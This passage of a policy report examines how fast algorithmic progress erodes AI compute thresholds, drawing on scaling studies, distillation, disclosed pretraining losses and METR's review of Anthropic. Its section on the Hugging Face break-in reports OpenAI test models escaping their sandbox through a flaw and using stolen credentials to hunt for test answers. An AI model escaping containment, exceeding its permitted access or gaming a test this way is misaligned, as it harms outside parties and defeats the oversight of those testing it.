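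The experimenters doubt that the data gains would be as large in bigger models. Low-quality training text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can absorb that text, and strict filtering may leave it so little data that it has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. If this pattern holds, data filtering benefits small developers more than large ones, while the transformer does the reverse. Gundlach and colleagues cite a test at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most common web datasets were within 3-fold of each other in efficiency, although the creators of the best dataset reported a 10-fold gain.

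The experimenters also think that the 3.7-fold figure undervalues model research, because much of it made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. Those problems don't arise in a run of 10^19 FLOP. The measurements are also noisy. One newer recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest scale, and the experimenters tuned only one setting carefully.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked more directly which innovations work without much compute. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it gives large gains at high compute but little or none at low compute. They class the transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent, and estimated from published results that the transformer gave a 20-fold to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts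 models a 7-fold to 11-fold gain. They estimated that the compute-independent advances gave gains of less than 2-fold each.

They then tested several advances on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Change to the baseline model | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (compute-dependent) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
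| Sparse attention (compute-dependent) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (compute-independent) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding (compute-independent) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The table is weak evidence for the distinction that Sanderson and colleagues say it supports. Neither compute-dependent change beat the baseline, and multi-query attention is a poor test because its main purpose is to make a finished model more efficient to run. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so those changes may help smaller models more. The experiment can't show what happens at 10^23 FLOP, because it covered only two model sizes that were close together and training stopped long before the models had finished improving.

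Their estimate for the transformer is more informative because it comes from larger runs. In the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, a model trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP matched or beat an earlier translation system that had used 23 times as much compute, and one trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP matched a system that had used 52 times as much. Between these two comparisons, the gain grows with compute with an exponent of 0.42, almost the same as in the LSTM experiments. But a 52-fold gain is only an eighth of what the power law predicts at that scale. Some of the difference arises because the earlier systems were not plain LSTMs. Still, the comparison gives some reason to believe that the gain grows with compute and to distrust the 14,000-fold figure.

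"Compute-dependent" is also a relative term. One A100 at full speed would perform 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP in less than a day, so a hobbyist can now afford an innovation that needed a serious research budget in 2017.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a summary by one of the co-authors, argues that large developers keep an advantage because they have the compute to test ideas that look useless in small experiments. This is plausible for discovering methods, but copying them takes much less compute. Once a company has published a method that works, a follower needs only enough compute to benefit from it. Secrecy about methods may therefore protect a leader more than scale dependence does.

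### Why real models improved faster

The experiments at small or fixed scale show much slower progress than the comparisons of finished models. The last column uses the erosion formula to calculate how long each rate would take to make a fixed threshold ten times too high.

| Evidence | g | Time until a fixed line is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, compute growing with the frontier | 2.2 | 2.9 years |
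| Forethought, compute held at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| Public recipes and data, compute held at 10^19 FLOP | 1.6 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the two scale-dependent innovations | 1.1 | More than 25 years |

Between 2022 and 2025, by contrast, language model developers' shared progress was about 3.5-fold a year, and Scher's median for the most efficient models was 16-fold. The switch from LSTMs cannot explain those figures, because leading language models were already transformers when the period began. Growth in training compute cannot explain them all either. Epoch AI points out that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

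Some of the difference may come from noise and from training aimed at benchmarks. The rest presumably comes from things the experiments left out, including private data, post-training and text written by other models. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because training can only reward a model for succeeding at a task if it sometimes succeeds, and small models may never do so. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. If Forethought is right, a developer needs a fairly capable model to benefit from much of the recent progress.

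### Distillation

A developer can also get a capable model by copying a better one. In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers questions, writes explanations or works through problems, and a smaller "student" model trains on the results. The teacher's text is usually cleaner than web pages, and the developer can tailor it to the tasks the student should learn. The saving can be large. DistilBERT used 3% of the original compute, although it was a small model from 2019.

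The saving looks so large partly because developers usually count only the compute used to train the student. If the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and the student took 10^24, the student appears 100 times more efficient. Including the teacher's training brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. Generating the training text takes additional compute. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a teacher that uses a trillion parameters needs 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, a fifth of what the student's training takes.

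Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a follower can use an existing model as the teacher instead of training one. Epoch AI explains that if the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce its capabilities with less compute, but it does not make higher capabilities possible at 10^25 FLOP. Leaders also use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, and Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

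It is unclear whether distillation can keep lowering the compute needed for a fixed capability every year. Adopting it brings a large one-time saving. After that, the compute needed falls further only if developers get better at distilling or if stronger teacher models produce better students of the same size. The ECI estimate of progress was 6-fold a year with known distilled models excluded and 5-fold with them included, which suggests that distillation is not the main source of measured progress. But the 6-fold estimate may still include distilled models whose developers never disclosed a teacher.

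The best-known follower is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose reasoning model seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute. Epoch AI considers this less surprising if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. It adds, however, that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese companies have been catching up.

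DeepSeek also had good methods of its own. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on somewhat better chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse. They attribute the saving to a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. The saving in FLOP may be smaller than the 11-fold saving in chip hours, since lower precision lets a chip perform more operations per hour. A threshold that counts operations would not reflect the part of the saving that comes from performing them faster.

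DeepSeek had far less compute than Meta, but it was not a small developer. Its final training run would have taken 2,000 chips 58 days and, at the $1.80 an hour used earlier for an H100, cost about $5 million, excluding staff and experiments. A developer at that scale can benefit from mixture-of-experts models and other innovations that do little for a university lab.

### Who could stay below a threshold

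Suppose the next major innovation behaves like the transformer, and a 10^26 FLOP run that uses it matches a run 50 times larger without it. If that gain grows with compute to the power of 0.42, developers who only want to match existing models save less. A capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, a 16-fold saving, and one that used to take 10^23 would take about 5 × 10^22, a twofold saving. The innovation would therefore bring last year's frontier capability well below the American thresholds and slightly below the EU's. The developers able to use it would be companies with millions of dollars to spend on a run, and a regulator could plausibly find and count them.

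Forethought draws two policy conclusions from this pattern. The first is that a hard cap on training would hold up better than the draft treaty's 3-fold rate suggests, so governments would have less need to restrict research. The second is that letting training runs keep growing while trying to slow algorithmic progress would work worse than planners expect, because at larger scales even a clumsy version of a scale-dependent method clearly beats the old one, so somebody would notice it. Both conclusions assume that most future gains will be scale-dependent, and the evidence for that mainly concerns pretraining loss.

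If most future gains come instead from data filtering and other improvements that work in small runs, more developers, including university groups and hobbyists, could stay below a threshold. But they would make slow progress at the public recipes' rate of 1.57-fold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would still take about 10^25 in five years, far beyond any hobbyist's budget.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, could be the earliest way for small developers to build capable models using less compute than a threshold, provided they can get enough output by paying for access to a leading model or running published weights. The quality of the leading model limits them more than their own research or chips do. Because that model must be trained first, a regulator who examines the largest training runs will usually have had a chance to see the capability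 before small developers reproduce it.

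## What do developers' own measurements show?

Outsiders have to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from what companies choose to publish, and in late 2026 two leading companies published more than usual. OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its main models on 22 November, and Anthropic did the same on 4 December. METR had already reported its findings from eleven weeks inside Anthropic on 5 November. These figures are good evidence that something sped up in 2026, but they narrow the range for g very little because both loss charts plot loss against date rather than training compute.

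### Thirteen models on one set of code

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue for shared safety standards based on them. OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average, over all tokens in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

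*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-6.2 Astra 47% and the unreleased model 48%.

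These data are better than those in the 2024 perplexity study. One company tested all the models on the same text, so differences in how laboratories run tests don't affect the comparison. The models are also the large ones that laws based on training compute are meant to cover, unlike most of those in the 2024 study.

The losses have fallen faster since early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. Before that month the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of drawing the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. The range is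 wide partly because the steeper line covers less than a year and only a few models.

A steepening line is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. If a company's compute and methods improve at a constant pace, its line should flatten.

### Loss without compute

It is tempting to conclude that algorithmic progress at OpenAI became seven times faster. The data can't show that, because a model's loss also falls when the developer trains it with more compute. Over a short stretch of the curve,

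yearly fall in loss = s × (log c + log g),

where the logarithms are to base 10, c is the factor by which training compute grows each year, and s is how much the loss falls when effective compute rises tenfold. Rearranged,

log g = (yearly fall in loss) / s − log c.

OpenAI's chart gives the yearly fall, 0.156, but not s or c. The table shows what that fall would mean for a few made-up values of each, none of them implausible.

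| Fall in loss per tenfold effective compute (s) | Yearly growth in training compute (c) | Implied g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5-fold | 260 |
| 0.05 | 30-fold | 44 |
| 0.1 | 5-fold | 7 |
| 0.1 | 30-fold | 1.2 |

So the same measured fall is compatible with very rapid algorithmic progress or almost none. Raschka wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would resolve much of the ambiguity, but someone would still have to know s, which shrinks as the loss nears its floor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki names the unknown floor as one of the difficulties with using loss as a standard.

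The same equation is more informative about the years before 2026. A fall of 0.022 a year means that effective compute grew 2.8-fold a year if s is 0.05, and only 1.7-fold if s is 0.1. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute alone grows about 5-fold a year. If OpenAI's pretraining runs had grown that fast, its algorithms would have had to get worse. It is much more plausible that the pretraining runs behind its released models barely grew while the company put its effort elsewhere.

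Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. This puts an upper limit on the size of those runs but doesn't show how fast they grew, which g depends on.

### A backlog released at once

In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the February break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw adds that it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Once the company fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated improvements and use computing capacity that had been available for a successful run. The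 five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra left time for at least one more large run, since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without insisting that it is what happened, and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

If gw is right, neither of METR's slopes is a good guide to OpenAI's normal pace. Research piled up unused during the flat years and was then released all at once in 2026, so the first slope understates the pace and the second overstates it. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice METR's first slope and about a quarter of its second. If this explanation is correct, the steep fall should slow once the backlog is gone. The unreleased model's loss is a further 0.03 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the backlog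 had not run out by November.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would hold more text and be harder to predict, so an equally good model would show a loss about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and the improvement would be 0.05 instead of almost nothing. A tokenizer change could therefore make the early part of the curve too flat, but it can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

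OpenAI concedes that the held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts that it is. A small set adds noise, but every model was tested on the same text, so much of the noise would affect them all similarly. The set also contains only code, which is a more likely source of distortion. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code than before, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on everything else.

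### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported the company's results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then stayed there for the next two Sonnet models, through February 2025. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, later reached 0.237. Anthropic and OpenAI tested on different text, so their loss levels are not comparable.

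METR added these figures to its analysis and, according to Techkoll, thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The size of the speedup depends on which models are counted. The loss fell by 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview. It has fallen about twice as fast since April, by 0.043 a year, if the end point is an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.225. If the end point is Fable 5.2, the total fall since April is only about half as large. The higher rate may partly reflect the selection of models, because the chart includes unreleased models only from August 2026 onwards. Released models appear some time after their training ends, so adding unreleased ones only at the end of the series makes the end look steeper.

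The contrast also fits the backlog explanation, because a company that kept improving its base models throughout would not have built up two years of unreleased research.

### Capability that loss misses

The loss figures describe a model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's post also included scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which show how much the loss figures leave out. The table gives the scores that 机器之心 reports. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones, so comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable than comparisons across the two companies.

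| Model | Loss, on its own developer's text | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

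GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Loss and score are also only loosely related in recent Claude models, though the differences are smaller. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the score rose by a similar 4.8 points.

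Open-weight models give a rough idea of how much progress generally doesn't show up in loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ECI scores still rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other material, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's code-only test. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to leading companies' closed models.

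In 2026 the mismatch runs the other way. If OpenAI's base models suddenly improved several times faster, its capability scores should also have risen faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break at that point. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how well the finished model uses a long answer. A model that uses many output tokens well can reason its way to a higher benchmark score even if its base model is no better. The balance between the two has varied over time across OpenAI's models, and both indices let a model write as much as it needs.

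On this account, OpenAI advanced in 2024 and 2025 mostly by teaching models to reason at length, and in 2026 more by improving the base model, while total progress was fairly steady. METR reviews such notes less than its reports and presents this one only as a possible explanation. The explanation fits the rows for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. It also means that multiplying an estimate of g by seven would be a mistake, because thresholds are meant to track capability, and OpenAI's capability scores show no sign of a sevenfold change.

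### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had far better access at Anthropic than outsiders usually get. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

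METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main statistical evidence is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

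METR also found that faster growth in compute does not explain the speed-up. That leaves better algorithms, data and post-training, which g measures together. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking personally, said of AI research generally that efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the acceleration. Kaplan goes further, saying algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth for several years.

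A doubling in the pace of capability is not a doubling of g. Suppose, as Ho, Denain and colleagues do for the ECI, that the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If capability starts to grow m times as fast while compute keeps growing by a factor of c each year, then all the extra growth has to come from efficiency, and

log g(new) = m × (log g + log c) − log c.

The table applies this to a company that starts with g = 3 and compute growing 5-fold a year.

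| METR's figure for the speed-up | m | New g | Time until a fixed line is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 4 | 1.7 years |
| All developers | 1.4 | 9 | 1.1 years |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 34 | 8 months |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 500 | 4 months |

The last figure is not believable as a yearly average, and the starting values come from the industry as a whole. But the table does show how much the conversion magnifies a small disagreement. Analysts who agree that Anthropic sped up by somewhere between 10% and 190% can disagree about g by a factor of more than 100. The best inside data so far therefore give a range about as wide as Ho's range from public data. They also cover only frontier progress at a single company, not catch-up progress.

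Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, according to METR. Anthropic's own summary is an example of how much interpretation can matter. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

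### Did reinforcement learning just arrive later?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous LessWrong thread still running in November 2026, offers a simpler explanation. In its account, the best ECI score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, about a year apart, rather than the whole industry's doubling twice. Anthropic took the lead because its pace before doubling was slightly faster than OpenAI's had been before its own. Nobody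 attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI doing the research, since the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

Other evidence supports the first half of this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting. METR's finding about Anthropic is likewise limited to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to turn into reinforcement learning exercises.

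The second half fits less well with Anthropic's own figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no change in loss, so post-training was already improving Anthropic's models by February 2025. Loss then fell by 0.029 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. Reinforcement learning cannot explain that fall, because loss measures the model before that stage. Better base models must have contributed, but they need not have come from AI-assisted research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, a larger line of models than Anthropic had offered before, fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had rejected a jump with no change of slope. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the move to a larger model, which would appear as compute rather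 than efficiency if Anthropic published the figures.

### How far ahead a past rate can reach

If g rose because each company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, a one-time change, it may stay at its new level, and a regulator can measure that level and project it when setting a threshold. If g rose because AI is speeding up the research, each improvement in the models could make the next one come sooner, and g would have no stable level to measure.

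If g stays at 3, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. If g starts at 3 but progress doubles in speed after the first year and then holds steady, g is 9 in the second and third years, and the requirement falls to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If progress instead doubles in speed every year, g is 9 in the second year and 81 in the third, and the requirement falls to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The last two cases are identical for the first two years, so a regulator who waited for data to distinguish them would have only one year of the three left.

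There are reasons to expect AI to speed up this kind of work in particular. Better data was the largest source of gains in Patel and Han's small training experiments of September 2026. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an observation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that an automated researcher could test many improvements to training data simply by training models on different mixtures and comparing them. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

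Several things could slow algorithmic progress. Patel and Han note that developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so much, and they did not test whether synthetic text can replace it. Experiments also need compute, no matter how many automated researchers propose them, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Scale-dependent innovations might also slow progress, since some of them become useful only when training runs grow. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this effect to be weak, guessing that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for growing compute to inflate the results much.

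None of the published rates accounts for this. The 2024 study covers the period up to 2023, the ECI and time-horizon estimates run to 2025, and the period METR uses as its slow baseline ends in October 2025. If METR's main estimate is even roughly right, these rates are averages from before the speed-up. They are still usable as a low estimate for the next year or so, but a treaty or statutory schedule might run for three years or more. Projecting the rates that far requires assuming that the speed-up at Anthropic was a one-time event or a quirk of the benchmarks. METR, which has seen the most evidence, leans towards neither explanation.

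## Have compute thresholds missed powerful models, and does that defeat compute monitoring?

The American thresholds do not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because those models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December and wrote that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take. McCandlish also said that California's rules did not cover an incident at OpenAI, in which AI models broke into another company's servers, because those rules rely on the 10^26 line. Both cases count against the existing thresholds, though not equally. Some readers of the disclosure concluded that compute monitoring as a whole may be failing.

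### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts post-training, so these models fall below the threshold by the law's own counting method. McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for each. It is also unclear whether the totals include compute used to generate synthetic training text or to train any larger models that these models learned from.

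In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of the compute behind leading models, suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too, while several earlier Opus models took less. If so, the law still covers Anthropic, because one model above the threshold makes the company a frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework if its revenue is large enough. But it doesn't have to publish transparency reports for its models below the threshold.

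The EU's lower threshold has probably missed fewer powerful models. McCandlish expects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic has recommended since June, would cover more Claude models. Some Claude models must therefore fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, where the EU already presumes systemic risk.

Anthropic had hinted at this in 2025. After the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company told him that Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced the correction, in which Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. Some may have been, but most of the models Anthropic released the following year were still under the threshold.

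Outsiders had little chance of working this out. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and now thinks they used perhaps half as much hardware as that guess implied. An error of this size matters for estimates of g. If two equally capable models come out a year apart and a researcher overestimates the newer one's compute by a factor of three, the estimate of g is too low by the same factor. If they come out two years apart, it is too low by a factor of 1.7. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models in particular, algorithmic progress has been faster than their data suggest. If they overestimated the compute of Anthropic's older models by the same factor, comparisons between Claude models are unaffected.

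Counts of models above the thresholds have the same weakness. Kumar and Manning's count depends on outsiders' estimates for many closed models, and their forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as before. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with smaller runs, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP may grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning expect. A regulator therefore could not infer from a low count that few powerful models exist.

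### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident is much weaker evidence against the compute line. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service linking their test environment to the internet and escaped through it. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into it with stolen credentials. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

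An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The official was referring to the type of incident, not to training compute. KQED explains that the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The incident would have gone unreported even if every model involved had taken 10^27 FLOP to train. OpenAI's models may also have been below the law's compute threshold, but lowering that threshold would not have made the incident reportable.

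State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a training-cost test, so if Wiener is right, the compute threshold is not why SB 53 failed to cover the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. The recommendations that California's governor announced in November also include broader incident reporting, and none of the main ones sets a new compute threshold.

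The episode also raised doubts about enforcement. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Whatever unit a threshold uses, it has little effect if the state can't tell whether the companies above it are following the law.

### From uncertain progress to a failed line

The Anthropic case fits a more general argument against compute thresholds, which goes roughly as follows.

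1. A given capability needs less training compute every year.
2. Nobody knows how fast the requirement is falling.
3. So nobody can say which capabilities lie below a given threshold.
4. So the threshold fails.

The evidence for the first premise is very good. Researchers' estimates of g differ by a large factor, but almost all are well above 1. However, the premise is about capabilities that already exist, and it does not imply that new ones will first appear in small training runs.

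The second premise is also true, but it matters less when the last measurement is recent. If g is between 2 and 50, the highest estimate of a compute requirement is 25 times the lowest a year after the measurement, but only 2.2 times the lowest after three months. A regulator who measured often could therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress.

The third step is wrong because it treats ignorance about future models and ignorance about current ones as the same problem. Regulators cannot know exactly what will fall below the threshold in 2029, because that depends on future research, but they could know what falls below it now. Anthropic had the compute figures and test results for its own models all year. Outsiders lacked them because leading developers keep training compute secret to protect themselves from competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing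 had a competitive downside but decided that the issue now mattered more. Secrecy was therefore the main reason nobody outside the company knew what the 10^26 threshold was missing in 2026, and a reporting requirement could have fixed that without anyone knowing g.

Under current state laws, however, step three is nearly true, because developers don't have to report capable models that fall below the threshold, and those are the models that would show the threshold is too high. Regulators learned about Anthropic's models because a company volunteered the information.

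Whether the threshold then fails, as the fourth step concludes, depends on what it is for. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it to decide where to look first, and they can accept that developers will eventually reproduce old capabilities with less compute. Their defence holds only if new capabilities appear above the threshold before they appear below it. The Anthropic disclosure is stronger evidence against this than any estimate of g, because some of the models below the threshold were at the frontier when they came out. Its strength depends on what McCandlish meant by advancing the frontier. A model can do that by being the best at one kind of task, or the best for its price, while a larger model remains more dangerous. If Nesov's guesses are right, the Claude models with the most alarming abilities were above the threshold.

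### A fixed number goes out of date

When President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, it was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4. It was meant for the next generation of models. Three years later, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP is about as good as one that would have taken

10^26 × g^3

with the methods of 2023. That is 8 × 10^26 FLOP if g is 2, 2.7 × 10^27 if g is 3 and 10^29 if g is 10. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model can now be equivalent to one eight times over the original line and remain exempt.

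The critics are therefore right on this point, and their argument doesn't depend on the uncertainty about g. Even if g were known to be exactly 2, the threshold would have become obsolete, though more predictably. Sara Hooker made an early version of this argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), with examples of small models that beat much larger ones. For instance, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion.

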